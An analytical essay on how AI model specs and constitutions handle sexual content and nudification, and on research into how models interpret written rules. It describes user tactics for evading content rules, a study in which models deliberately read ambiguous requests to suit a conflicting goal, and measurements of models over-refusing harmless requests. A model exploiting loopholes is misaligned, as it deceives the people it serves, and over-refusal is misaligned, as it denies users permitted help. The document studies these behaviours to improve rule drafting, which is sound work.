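OpenAI's rule on erotica for adults has changed considerably. The first draft, announced in *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), barred models from responding with "not safe for work" content. Many users and developers asked for a "grown-up mode", and in February 2025 OpenAI published a revision that stressed people's freedom to explore, debate and create without arbitrary restrictions. By October 2025 the rule barred erotica and depictions of illegal or non-consensual sex except in "scientific, historical, news, artistic or other contexts where sensitive content is appropriate". OpenAI set this rule at system level, where it can vary rules by product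 or by the user's age without changing the root rules.

The exception is circular, since it permits sensitive content wherever sensitive content is appropriate. In one example that narrows it, a user asks for a steamy story about two people having sex on a train, and the recommended reply is a story without explicit detail. Any story is arguably artistic, so the example must mean that being fiction is not enough to qualify for the exception. In another example, a user asks a plain biological question about intercourse, and the spec marks a refusal as a violation. The two examples limit both the exception and the rule, much as legal precedents would.

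The spec had no instruction to the model that named fake intimate images of real people. In its discussion of erotica, OpenAI promised "a hard line" against sexual deepfakes and revenge porn, but only in a comment on its plans for adult content. The instruction on erotica may not cover a nudified photograph, which is not obviously erotica. A model could still refuse in case A by applying the root rule against facilitating illicit behaviour or the instruction to consider the interests of third parties. That takes more inference than applying a rule that names the conduct, so the model has more chances to make a mistake.

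### Transforming what the user supplies

OpenAI's 2025 spec told models to translate, summarise, classify or reformat material that the user had provided, even if the output would normally be restricted or sensitive. For example, a model could translate an abusive message for a content moderator, a request it would have to refuse if it treated the translation as its own speech. The model could not add new disallowed material, fill in missing parts or fetch the content from a link. OpenAI reasoned that transforming the material adds little risk because the user already has it, and that many simpler tools can do the same job.

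Nudification doesn't fit the wording of the rule on transformations, even when the user supplies the photograph, because the model would be inventing a body that the photograph doesn't contain. The reason for allowing transformations doesn't apply either, since the user has a picture of the woman clothed and doesn't already have one of her naked.

A leaked nude photograph is a harder case. Suppose an ex-boyfriend uploads a real one and asks the model to crop or mirror it. He already has the picture, and the model would add no new sexual content. But the victim is harmed when the picture spreads, and a cropped copy may escape the federal duty to remove identical copies. OpenAI's argument about added risk works for dangerous knowledge, where the harm comes from someone having the information, but is much weaker for private images. Under the spec, the model should also assume that the user has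 the right to supply the material, which is in doubt here. A strict reader could argue that the exception does not cover photographs, because most of the listed transformations are things people do to text. OpenAI relies on monitoring and reports of unauthorised content to catch such misuse, because the model often lacks the context to judge.

### The letter, the spirit and the argument

Under OpenAI's spec, the model should respect both the letter and the spirit of its instructions. However, a higher rule overrides a user's request that conflicts with either the rule's wording or the intent behind it.

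That test would catch both men in Fuller's railway station example, the one with the pillow because he defeats the purpose of the rule against sleeping, and the passenger dozing upright because he breaks its wording. A model that follows the test literally would block content that evades a rule's wording, but it would also still block harmless content that the wording happens to cover. Other parts of the spec may reduce this second problem, since they instruct the model to assume good intentions and never to refuse unless the rules require it. How much they help depends on which passage the model gives more weight.

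Under the spec, a model should also not let a user's message influence how it interprets a higher rule, whether the message is an order, a moral appeal or a logical argument for a more convenient reading. It should generally decline to debate the matter. This is a defence against adversarial reinterpretation. No court could adopt it, since hearing arguments for rival readings is a large part of what courts do, but a model has reason to be stricter because thousands of people may try the same argument on it and reword it until it works.

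This disadvantages an honest user with a good argument. The surgeon in case H can't extend the medical exception to her preview by arguing that it ought to apply. She can state facts, such as that she is a surgeon and the patient has agreed, and the model can apply the exception to them. The dispute is then about whether the user is telling the truth rather than what the rule means.

### Anthropic's constitution

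Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, contains seven absolute constraints. One forbids generating child sexual abuse material, but none covers intimate images of adults. For nearly everything outside these constraints, Anthropic explains its reasons at length and asks the model to weigh the considerations itself.

Anthropic accepts that rules are more predictable and harder to manipulate, but it has two reasons not to rely on them. One is Hart's point that nobody can foresee every situation. The other is that if a company trains a model on a narrow rule that serves the person badly, such as always recommending professional help, the model may learn something broader, for instance that it cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. Statutes don't carry this second risk because they don't form citizens' characters.

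The absolute constraints apply in flagrant cases, where the model knows that it would be doing the forbidden thing or thinks it quite likely, much like a scienter (knowledge) requirement in a statute. When the model is less sure, for example about whether a person in a story is a minor, it uses ordinary judgment and may well still refuse. Where the constraints apply, a persuasive argument for an exception is supposed to make the model more suspicious. OpenAI gets much the same result by telling its models not to engage with such arguments.

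Explaining the reasons for a rule also records its purpose, which AI training usually fails to do. The constitution asks Claude to use the interpretation that makes the document most coherent, based on its text, its explanations and Anthropic's broader intentions. A model given the reasons non-consensual images are harmful can use them to decide the cases of the bikini, the headscarf and the label without a list. But this approach makes it harder to predict what is allowed. A customer who wants to know in advance whether a swimwear shop's fitting tool is acceptable gets more help from a rule than from a discussion of values, and two runs of the same model may weigh the considerations differently.

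OpenAI and Anthropic differ less than they appear to. OpenAI has always asked its models to use some judgment, and its October 2026 revision added guidance on doing so in unfamiliar situations, according to Releasebot. Anthropic's usage policy is largely a list of prohibitions.

### How users stretch the wording

Exceptions for art and education are easy to abuse, because a user can call almost any picture artistic. The purpose of the exception limits this more than its wording does. An anatomy lesson may need nudity but not a colleague's face. Artistic merit also doesn't replace the consent that the usage policies require. A model that checks only whether the context is creative will miss both points and apply the exception to almost any picture.

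Claims about consent and age are harder to handle because some of them are true. The 2025 spec treated unverifiable claims in two ways. For transformations, the model assumes that the user has permission. But in an example about political persuasion, a 41-year-old father asks the model to change his mind about a candidate, and the model should offer general arguments without tailoring them to him. OpenAI notes that tailoring them would let anyone get around the rule by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate. By the same reasoning, the model should not rely on the claim of a man who uploads a colleague's photograph and writes "this is me", or on the claim of the woman in case G, who is telling the truth.

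Asking users what they intend would not help much, because liars will give the right answer and honest users may feel accused. OpenAI tells its models never to ask about intent as a way of deciding whether to refuse. Anthropic's constitution suggests imagining the same message sent by a thousand different people and choosing the best reply across all of them. If the request is to translate a rude letter, a few liars hardly matter. Refusing everyone is easier to defend for nudification, because each liar creates a victim while honest users lose only some convenience. The surgeon's preview is a closer call, because a refusal would deprive her honest patients of something that matters to them.

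When OpenAI is unsure of a user's age, it defaults to the under-18 experience. Its principles for users under 18, added in December 2025, put teenagers' safety first even where that conflicts with other goals. This default covers only the user and doesn't establish the age of a person in an uploaded photograph.

A company can also verify users before the conversation starts. OpenAI gives approved organisations a classifier that helps reviewers find child sexual abuse material, and according to Releasebot, organisations must apply and be verified to get access. Anthropic runs verification programmes for some work in cybersecurity and the life sciences. A similar scheme could let a surgical clinic use a preview tool without the model having to rely on unverified claims, though it would not help a private person editing her own picture.

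Another method is to replace a forbidden term with a milder one. The user describes nudity without the word "naked", or calls a character an adult while giving her all the characteristics of a child. Grok's leotards got around the bikini rule in a similar way. Under OpenAI's spec, disguised content, such as content written in code or another language, counts as the content itself. A euphemism is a subtler disguise, and catching one depends on the model considering the purpose of the request. Anthropic's ban on sexualising minors "in fictional settings" helps here, because it applies to how the text treats the character, regardless of what the user calls her.

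Cautious readings of a policy also cause problems. In a thread on OpenAI's community forum complaining that ChatGPT refused what its policy allowed, one user reported a ChatGPT response stating that explicit content would never be permitted again. Such a response is poor evidence of OpenAI's plans, and Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had recently announced that it would allow erotica for adults. The user asked what "erotica" meant, which was a fair question because the rule on erotica didn't define the word.

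### An example that became a permission

Examples can clarify a rule's general wording, as the train story does, but a bad example can contradict the rule. In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what the company's staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training its chatbots. It gave romantic or sensual conversation with a child as an example of acceptable behaviour. Meta confirmed the document was genuine. A spokesman said the examples were erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies, which prohibited sexualising children, and that Meta had removed them.

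Both of his statements can be true. The policy was a general standard, and someone had to decide what "sexualising" covered. A contractor grading a chatbot's reply has little time, and if the guidelines label a matching example "acceptable", the contractor will probably follow it rather than reason from the general ban. A lawyer would do the same, since courts usually prefer a specific provision to a general one. If the grade then goes into training, the model learns what the example allows without being trained on the policy that the example contradicts.

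The guidelines also said that a chatbot must not describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. The drafters presumably meant this as an added protection, but readers naturally infer from an age limit that the rule is different above it, and here that inference exposed teenagers. A ban covering everyone under 18 would have been shorter and safer.

The document warned that its standards did not necessarily describe ideal or even preferable outputs. "Acceptable" apparently meant the worst output a grader should pass. The warning could have little effect, because a grader who has to pass or fail a reply cannot record that it was acceptable but bad.

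Some of the document's other examples were better. It told the chatbot to refuse a request for a nude picture of a famous singer. If a user asked for a picture of her topless with her hands over her breasts, the chatbot could deflect by showing her holding an enormous fish instead. The picture the user asked for might not have counted as intimate under the US federal list, which requires an *uncovered* nipple.

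## Whether AI models agree on what a written rule means

Companies have AI models follow written rules and grade whether other models have followed them. If two models interpret a rule differently, what it prohibits depends on which model applies it. Researchers have tested for such differences by giving several models the same rule and conversation and comparing their verdicts.

### Measuring disagreement

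He and colleagues measured disagreement with *Shannon entropy*, which is 0 when all the judges agree and rises as they divide more evenly. If a share *p* of the judges say that a response complies with a rule and the rest say that it doesn't, the entropy is:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Suppose five judges consider whether a bikini edit (case B) complies with a rule against intimate images. If three say yes and two say no, *p* is 0.6. The first term is 0.6 × 0.74 = 0.44 and the second is 0.4 × 1.32 = 0.53, so the entropy is 0.97. If four say yes and one says no, the entropy is 0.72. If all five agree, it is 0. The maximum of 1 requires an even split, which five judges can't produce.

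Entropy doesn't depend on which answer is right, so it is 0 whether five judges all allow a nudified photograph or all block it.

### Fifty-six rules and five judges

He et al. took 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in 2023, a list of short principles for choosing the better of two responses. They reworded each principle as a requirement, such as "Your response must not be threatening or aggressive." Five open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families then judged, yes or no, whether responses complied. The responses came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The models applied all 56 rules to 1,000 conversations, then the five most disputed rules to 5,000.

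For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations. The judges disagreed most often, 94% of the time, on a rule that a response must "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", fair treatment and protection against discrimination. They disagreed 86% of the time about whether a response showed "a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

Much of this disagreement may be about whether a rule applies. If a user asks for a pancake recipe and gets one, the judge must still decide whether the recipe clearly recognises a right to equality. One judge may fail the recipe because it doesn't mention equality, while another may consider the rule irrelevant. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, give the example of a school policy that bans AI for homework and a student who uses AI to quiz herself.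 The policy neither prohibits this nor clearly permits it. They therefore ask each rater both questions and average the answers, whereas He and colleagues asked only one.

A rule against fake intimate images would cause this problem less often, since a pancake recipe plainly complies with it. Most of the 56 rules state vague values, and none defines a class of content by listing its elements, as a statute would. The finding about the 20 rules therefore probably overstates how often models would disagree about such a definition in everyday use. But random conversations contain few borderline cases like the bikini edit, so the study provides little evidence about how models would handle them.

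### Telling the judges how to read

Courts use rules of thumb called canons to choose between readings of a statute. He et al. turned these into 12 strategies to add to an AI judge's instructions. The "narrow" strategy is to apply the ordinary meaning of the words without guessing at their purpose, and the "broad" strategy is to choose whichever reading best serves that purpose. "Negative implication" means treating a list as complete, so a definition that names genitals and nipples would exclude buttocks.

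Giving all five judges the same strategy usually reduced disagreement, but the best strategy depended on the rule.

| What the response must do | Average entropy, no strategy | Best strategy | Average entropy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a right to equality | 0.81 | Negative implication | 0.55 |
| Desire only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | Give every word some effect | 0.57 |
| Be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | Negative implication | 0.43 |
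| Minimise assumptions about the user | 0.59 | Broad, or read the parts as compatible | 0.40 |
| Show caution | 0.56 | Read the parts as compatible | 0.42 |

Even the best strategy left much disagreement, and a badly chosen one could increase it. On the rule about human control, telling the judges not to extend the rule to cases it doesn't mention raised the entropy slightly, to 0.67. A developer therefore can't apply one canon to a whole spec.

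He and colleagues also tested how the models read rules when given no strategy. For conversations in which the narrow and broad strategies led a model to opposite verdicts, they checked which verdict matched the one it gave without a strategy. All five models leaned towards the broad reading on average, but this varied by rule. Most of them read a rule against offending non-western cultural traditions narrowly.

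In this experiment, a "broad" reading follows a rule's purpose, which can make the rule either stricter or more lenient. A judge who reads Fuller's rule against sleeping in railway stations this way would fine a man who has settled in with a pillow but is still awake, and would let off a passenger who dozed while waiting for a train.

### Rewriting rules automatically

He and colleagues then tried to reduce disagreement by having a model rewrite the rules. They took five rules on which the 12 strategies often led one judge model to different verdicts. In one method, a second model saw three hard cases and proposed ten new versions of a rule. The researchers kept the version with the lowest entropy and repeated the process until the entropy stopped falling. In the other method, they used reinforcement learning to train the rewriting model, rewarding it for agreement across the 12 strategies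 and for staying close to the original text.

The best revisions that also kept roughly the original meaning nearly eliminated disagreement on 5,000 conversations that the rewriting model had not seen.

| Subject of the rule | Original wording | Revised wording | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torture and cruelty | "discourage and oppose" | "not promote or condone" | 0.265 | 0.027 |
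| Privacy, property and reputation | "respect" | "not infringe upon" | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Freedom of thought and expression | "respect" | "not contain any content that violates" | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Threats to humanity | "minimize" | "prioritize actions that reduce" | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Long-term risks to humanity | "minimize" | "prioritize actions that reduce" | 0.337 | 0.016 |

The first three revisions turn a duty into a prohibition, which settles whether the pancake recipe complies but also changes what the rule requires. A neutral account of a medieval torture device might break the original rule because it doesn't oppose torture, but it complies with the prohibition.

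It is less obvious why the last two revisions helped, since "prioritize actions that reduce" is hardly clearer than "minimize". The readings may now agree that ordinary responses comply or agree that they fail, and the entropy scores can't distinguish these cases because a rule that every response breaks would also score 0.

The first method sometimes increased agreement by producing a rule that no longer served its original purpose. For example, it rewrote the rule about long-term risks to require "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme". Judges can easily agree on whether a response contains a song. When seven people compared the revisions with the originals, a majority thought this method had kept the meaning of only one of the five rules, while the version of reinforcement learning that trained on all five rules together had kept the meaning of all five.

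The 12 readers in this experiment were one model following 12 different instructions, and such a panel can miss disagreements between models. On the equality rule, one model's 12 readings almost always matched (their entropy never exceeded 0.029), while the five separate models had an average entropy of 0.81. A revision that works for one model may therefore fail when a different model applies it. He and colleagues leave larger systems with several judges to future work.

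### Frontier models reading OpenAI's spec

The judges in that study were fairly small models that are now old. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, tested twelve leading models of 2025 from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. They took 3,307 values that Claude had expressed in real conversations and used models to write requests that set two of them against each other. In one, a user wants an exciting story, with no moral lesson, about 14-year-old shoplifters. Many of the requests were also slanted towards one of the two values, which made a neutral answer harder to give.

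This produced over 300,000 distinct requests. A grader scored each answer from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favours it). At least two of the models differed significantly in more than 220,000 cases, and most of the models diverged in more than 70,000.

These figures don't show that the models read the same rule differently, because the companies trained them on different documents and data. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that gaps in a spec may not be the only cause of the divergence. They also relied mainly on Claude models for the scoring.

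A second part of the study gives better evidence of how models interpret a rule, because they all worked from the same text. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each received OpenAI's full model spec and judged whether 5,000 responses from OpenAI's models complied with it. Claude flagged 48% of the responses as violations or unclear, while the other two flagged about 36%. Pairs of graders agreed on 68% to 77% of the responses. Agreement among all three, corrected for chance, was 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement.

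The researchers checked the disputed cases and found that most came from different interpretations of the spec and not from carelessness. Three of their examples involve different kinds of gap in the wording:

- A parent wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. o3 accepted it because it contained nothing false. Claude thought that leaving out established theories broke the requirement of factual accuracy. The dispute is about whether an omission can be inaccurate.
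- A user asked how a bank scores loan applicants, and the model gave a simplified example. Claude accepted this as education, but o3 called it financial advice that lacked the necessary disclaimer. Here the graders disagreed about what the regulated category covers.
- A user asked for her great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in Gen-Z slang, and the model refused. Gemini approved, because the spec lets a model push back like a conscientious employee. Claude called the refusal a violation, because the spec lets users have their own material transformed.

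In the third case, both provisions are fairly clear on their own, but the spec has no rule for which one takes precedence. The same conflict could arise if a user uploads an intimate photograph and asks the model to crop it. Defining "intimate" more precisely would not help the graders decide that case.

Claude was stricter overall but more lenient about the bank, so a developer could not correct for the differences by adjusting one grader's threshold. The agreement score is well below the 0.736 that Fontana and colleagues' human annotators reached on whether Grok had produced sexualised imagery. The comparison is rough, because Zhang and colleagues designed their requests to make principles conflict.

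### The same rule in different words

A single model may even reach different judgments when someone rewords a rule. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, gave AI judges a safety policy and a record of an AI agent's actions, and asked whether those actions were safe. They then reworded the policy, and three human annotators had to confirm that its meaning had not changed. They also repeated the original question several times to subtract random variation.

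Moving exceptions out of the clauses they qualified and into a section at the front had the largest effect of these rewordings on three of the four small judges. DeepSeek-V3.2 changed 9.1% more of its verdicts after this move than when the question was repeated unchanged, and the figure was over 6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The TAKE IT DOWN Act and many company policies collect their exceptions in one place, so a small model might apply them differently if a drafter moved the exceptions.

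The larger GPT-5.6 Sol did much better. Rewording changed its verdicts no more often than repeating the question did. Weng and colleagues nevertheless rate it "fragile", because 31% of its changed verdicts concerned clear cases. Random variation is a likelier cause of those changes than rewording, since two identical runs also gave different verdicts about 6% of the time. The model still responded to changes of substance, and when the researchers replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, 59% of its verdicts changed, all in the expected direction.

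So the stronger model seems mostly insensitive to phrasing, at least for the short policies in this test. Many companies will still use smaller models as judges because they are cheaper and faster.

### Do models look for loopholes?

The judges in these studies had no goal that favored either verdict. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) gave models a goal that conflicted with an ambiguous request. In one test, a model was told to keep as many of its gold rings as possible while complying with the user, who then asked for "some" rings. Giving the user one ring satisfies a very literal reading of "some", though the user plainly wants more.

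Llama 3.1 70B handed over only one item in 318 of 480 trials, and Gemini 2.0 Flash often did the same. When the researchers asked separately what the user meant, both models correctly answered that the user wanted more than one. They could interpret the request correctly but still acted on the reading that suited their goal. Several other models, including the Qwen models, handed over more items.

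A second test used rules of the form "A and B or C", which can mean "(A and B) or C" or "A and (B or C)". A content policy can easily contain this ambiguity, for example if it bans pictures that are "realistic and intimate or degrading". The nude caricature in case E is degrading but not realistic, so the policy bans it only under the first grouping.

The models applied such rules to a card game and to a tax bill. For each rule, Choi and colleagues added a version with the two outcomes swapped. A model that always grouped the words the same way would gain from one version and lose from the other, while a model that chose its reading by the result could gain from both. Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose by the result most often, though far from always. In one card game, it set out both groupings in its written reasoning and then argued for the one worth more points. The tax results are harder to interpret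 because many models thought the government would prefer people to pay less.

This is adversarial reinterpretation by the model itself, but the researchers gave it the motive. The experiments show that some models could exploit an ambiguity to reach a goal, but don't establish how often models look for one unprompted. The models tested are also at least a generation old. Still, ordinary products can create the same conflict between a goal and a rule. For example, a business might tell an image editor to fulfil as many requests as possible without producing nudity, which gives the model a reason to read "nudity" narrowly.

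### Broad readings and over-refusal

A tendency towards broad readings could cause over-refusal if a model thinks a rule has a wider purpose than its drafters intended. A model that thinks a rule on intimate images exists to keep nudity off the service will refuse the surgeon's preview in case H, but the same broad approach will lead it to help if it thinks the rule exists to protect people who haven't consented. He and colleagues found some support for the first possibility, as the models' uninstructed verdicts often matched a strategy that gives general words their full breadth and rarely matched those that restrict a rule's scope.

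AI models still often refuse harmless requests on some tests. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested six current models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on nearly 6,000 harmless requests, many of which look dangerous, from public test suites. The models now refuse few of the requests in the older suites, but they refused between 15% and 45% of those in a newer suite, FalseReject.

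However, many such refusals don't seem to come from reading a rule. Jordan attributes much of the over-refusal by Claude Opus 5 to a separate classifier that blocks requests. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues had found the same cause when Claude 4 Opus refused to provide a study plan for synthetic biology. They also found models refusing to write ordinary code in the programming language Rust that used its "unsafe" feature, a technical term unrelated to hacking. The larger models made this mistake while the smaller ones answered correctly.

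*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) compared 19 models on 141 requests about protein design. Each set of three requests applied the same task to a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous germ, and one from a toxin or pathogen under the strictest controls. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Some refusals were presumably justified, so the range doesn't measure over-refusal alone. Grok 4.20 best distinguished the risk levels, although six models refused more often.

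In that test, 99.8% of the refusals by Anthropic's models carried the same reason code. Weidener and colleagues conclude that these refusals probably came from a filter on Anthropic's service, not from a model evaluating each request. Rewriting the model's spec would do little about refusals from a filter, because the filter operates separately from the model.

None of these measurements shows that a model refused because it read a particular rule broadly, so the link remains a plausible guess. They also concern text and biology more than pictures. *OVERT* (2025), a benchmark for image generators, is closer to intimate images. It contains 4,600 harmless prompts that models might wrongly refuse and 1,785 unsafe ones. But it tests models that create pictures from text, whereas the woman in case G and the surgeon would start from a photograph.

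### When every reader is wrong

Models that agree can all be wrong. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, all five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The graders found that the refusals broke the spec, which allowed models to present views from across the spectrum of opinion. The models may have relied on the spec's requirement of factual accuracy instead, and it is debatable which principle should have prevailed. Comparing the models' answers would not have revealed the violation or the conflict between the two principles.

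Sometimes a rule has no single correct reading. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) discusses the question of whether an ambulance counts as a vehicle under a ban on vehicles in a park, and the case of an American judge who consulted a language model about the ordinary meaning of a disputed term. A judge would normally compare the possible meanings and give reasons for choosing one. A model that supplies an answer without doing this can make a contested question look settled.

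Agreement among models is also only a moderate guide to agreement among people. Dong and colleagues wrote 20 versions of a university speech policy and had 30 people apply each one to 20 real controversies. They also had a model simulate 30 different people doing a similar task. The versions that divided the simulated raters tended to divide the real ones too, but the correlation was 0.48, where 1 would mean an identical ranking.

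The closest evidence on intimate images comes from Fontana and colleagues' study of Grok, in which Qwen3.5 produced many false positives. Five copies of that model might have agreed on most of these errors and scored close to 0 on entropy, but a service that relied on them would then have blocked the same lawful pictures every time.

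## Ways of drafting that reduce both loopholes and overreach

Drafters cannot control how a court or an AI model will read a rule, but they can leave fewer decisions to the reader and give better guidance on the rest. Most methods for this are older than AI, and legislators developed many of them in response to drug makers and tax planners, who had the money and patience to search a definition for gaps.

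### Defining by effect instead of technology

Drug laws have traditionally relied on lists of banned chemicals. A chemist who changes a few atoms in a listed drug gets an unlisted one that may work just as well. Zencense Incenseworks, an American company that sold a smokable product called spice, switched ingredients as the government added one after another to the list, according to the government's lawyers in *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (Prelogar, Argentieri and Romano, 2024).

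The UK's Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 defines substances by their effects rather than their chemistry. It bans the supply of any substance that can affect a person's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system, but exempts alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, food, medicines and drugs that other laws already control.

The Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018) found that 332 retailers had stopped selling new psychoactive substances within six months of the Act taking effect. Use among adults fell considerably, mainly among those aged 16 to 24, and the review found no sign that the Act had harmed any exempt trade. But street dealers took over much of the supply, use in prisons stayed high, and new substances kept appearing. The Home Office suggested that chemists still had a reason to invent them, because Britain's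 older drug law carried heavier penalties and other countries had their own laws to evade. Because the ban covered the whole country, the review had no comparison group and could not prove that the Act caused the changes. *The United Kingdom's Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (Humphries, 2022) reviewed later data and described a gap between politically expedient legislation and real reductions in harm.

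A definition based on effect closes the loophole for new technology, but it covers so much that it depends heavily on its exemptions. The effect also needs proof. Defendants in several British cases argued that laboratory tests did not show that synthetic cannabinoids would affect a person, but the courts rejected the argument.

Minnesota's nudification law uses this method, since its coverage depends on what the finished picture shows and not on whether AI made it. However, no laboratory test can establish whether a picture is degrading. Decisions will be more consistent if drafters define prohibited content by effects visible in the image, such as an exposed breast, than by effects on the victim or the audience.

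### A closed list with a limited general clause

The US Congress kept its list of drugs and added a general clause in 1986. Under the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act, courts treat an unlisted drug as a listed one if its chemical structure and effect are both "substantially similar" to those of a listed drug and the seller intends people to consume it. This clause is narrower than the British definition because it covers only drugs similar to those already on the list.

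Even so, judges have struggled with it. In *United States v. Forbes* (1992), Judge Babcock dismissed charges because the definition, as applied to the drug at issue, gave neither fair warning nor protection against arbitrary enforcement. A later appeals opinion on FindLaw notes that no federal appeals court has held the Act unconstitutional, but quotes an earlier ruling that experts can disagree about whether two molecules are substantially similar. In *United States v. Galecki* (2023), the Ninth Circuit read "substantially similar" as requiring two chemicals to share most of their arrangement of atoms and bonds, and upheld the drug convictions of Zencense's owners.

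Prosecutions under the general clause are also "cumbersome and resource intensive", in the Department of Justice's words. Each new jury has to assess the chemistry for itself, and juries reach inconsistent results, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Class-Wide Scheduling of Fentanyl-Related Substances (FRS)* (2025).

In 2018 the Drug Enforcement Administration tried a more exact method for relatives of the opioid fentanyl, banning a whole class defined by particular changes to the fentanyl molecule. Congress made the ban permanent in July 2025. Prosecutors no longer have to persuade a jury that such a drug is similar to a listed one. But the class contains thousands of chemicals, many of them unstudied. Critics cited in the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025) argue that the definition covers inactive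 substances and misses dangerous opioids with a different structure or with changes it does not name. Sentencing data identify only two people sentenced over these substances in 2019 and one in 2020, too few to show how well the definition works.

A definition of intimate images can list body parts and then add a clause for comparable content. England and Wales combine a list with a reasonable-person standard, while the US federal definition relies mostly on its list. The clause should specify how the content must be comparable. "Comparably sexual" gives a reader more guidance than "similar", though people will still disagree about whether some images, such as those of people in leotards, qualify.

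### General anti-avoidance rules in tax

Tax codes contain many exact rules, and planners design transactions that follow a rule's wording but defeat its purpose. Many countries therefore have a *general anti-avoidance rule* that lets the tax authority cancel the benefit of such a scheme.

Britain's version, enacted in 2013, applies only to arrangements that "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". Lawyers call this the double reasonableness test. Even when a judge thinks a scheme is unreasonable, the rule doesn't apply if someone else could reasonably accept it. Before using the rule, the tax authority must get an opinion from an advisory panel, and courts must take that opinion into account. The panel's first published opinion, in 2017, went against a scheme that rewarded company directors with gold bullion.

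The double test protects ordinary tax planning but misses some avoidance. The Supreme Court of Canada made a similar trade-off in *Canada Trustco* (2005), giving taxpayers the benefit of the doubt when it was unclear whether they had abused the law. Parliament strengthened the Canadian rule in 2024.

U.S. courts had long disregarded transactions without economic substance, and Congress wrote that doctrine into the tax code in 2010. A transaction passes only if it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position, apart from the tax saved, and the taxpayer has a substantial purpose other than saving tax. Congress left the courts to decide when the doctrine is relevant, so taxpayers can still be unsure whether they face the test.

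An AI company could borrow the British design. Its model would refuse a request under the general clause only if no reasonable person who understood the rule's purpose would think the request acceptable. Staff would rule on hard cases and publish their decisions. This would reduce over-refusal but would let some harmful borderline requests through.

### Several elements, each decided separately

Requiring several elements reduces overreach, because an innocent act that meets one will often fail another, but the drafter has to make clear that all of them are required. Congress split its definition of a controlled substance analogue into three paragraphs, on structure, actual effect, and claimed or intended effect, and joined them with a single "or". On a literal reading, any one paragraph is enough, so strong coffee might qualify if a jury thought its effect close enough to that of a banned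 stimulant. Most courts have required a similar structure as well as a similar effect, but an opinion on FindLaw cites one appeals court that stated the test as alternatives in 1990 and another that declined to decide the question in 2002. Congress could have avoided the dispute by putting "and" after the first paragraph.

A statute's precise elements can also make up for a vague one. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a seller of drug analogues can be convicted only if they knew either that the substance was controlled or what features made it an analogue. The Court added that a knowledge requirement eases concerns about vagueness.

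This protection disappears if the reader treats proof of one element as proof of another. Iqbal Makkar and Gaurav Sehgal ran a convenience store in Oklahoma. When questions arose about the incense they sold, they offered to let state officers test it and to stop selling it until the results came in. Federal prosecutors charged them anyway. At trial, the judge told the jury that if the men knew the incense had an effect similar to marijuana's, it could infer that they also knew its chemical structure was similar to a banned drug's.

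In *United States v. Makkar* (2015), Gorsuch, then an appeals judge, threw out the verdicts. He pointed out that Tylenol and aspirin both relieve pain, but most scientists do not put them in the same chemical group.

An AI grader could make the same mistake. If it is told that a woman did not consent to an edit, it may too readily classify the picture as intimate. A developer could reduce this risk by asking the grader about each element separately and combining the answers with a fixed rule. This takes more computing time, and the drug cases are only an analogy, so the developer would have to test whether it helps.

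### Stating the purpose

A stated purpose helps readers decide cases that the wording leaves open, and it should address both loopholes and overreach. In 2024, Canada added a preamble to its tax anti-avoidance rule describing the rule as a balance between taxpayers' need for certainty and the government's duty to protect the tax base. A preamble that mentioned only lost revenue would have encouraged officials to extend the rule.

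The preamble of OpenAI's model spec is meant to help resolve ambiguity, but the model is not supposed to pursue the preamble's goals independently. Otherwise, a model could ignore a specific rule on the grounds that doing so benefits humanity.

The evidence that stating a rule's purpose prevents loopholes is weak. In Choi and colleagues' gold-ring experiment, some models correctly identified what the user meant but still exploited the ambiguity. A stated purpose helps readers who want to apply the rule correctly, but to constrain readers with a reason to evade it, the purpose has to be part of the test for compliance, as it is in the British tax rule.

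### Exceptions that a label cannot satisfy

The American analogue law covers only drugs intended for human consumption, so sellers tried to avoid it by denying that their products were meant to be consumed. Stephen McFadden, the defendant in the 2015 case, sold "bath salts" under names like Speed and labelled many of them "not for human consumption", a phrase adapted from the Act. Zencense called its spice potpourri and told staff to describe the varieties as "aromas" instead of "flavors". One of its owners told a federal agent that he didn't know whether people smoked it and didn't want to know. The company sold it to smoke shops for about 90 times the price of ordinary potpourri.

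Congress responded in 2018 by amending the U.S. Code's *Treatment of controlled substance analogues*, which now lists evidence a court may consider when deciding whether a substance was intended for human consumption. The evidence includes the marketing, how the substance's price compares with that of the product it is sold as, and whether it is useful for its advertised purpose. A lack of marketing for human consumption is not enough by itself to show that people were not meant to consume it.

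The same approach suits exceptions for art, medicine and consent. A clinic whose identity the company has checked has supplied evidence, but a user who writes "for an art project" has only labeled the request. This approach disadvantages honest people who can offer only their word.

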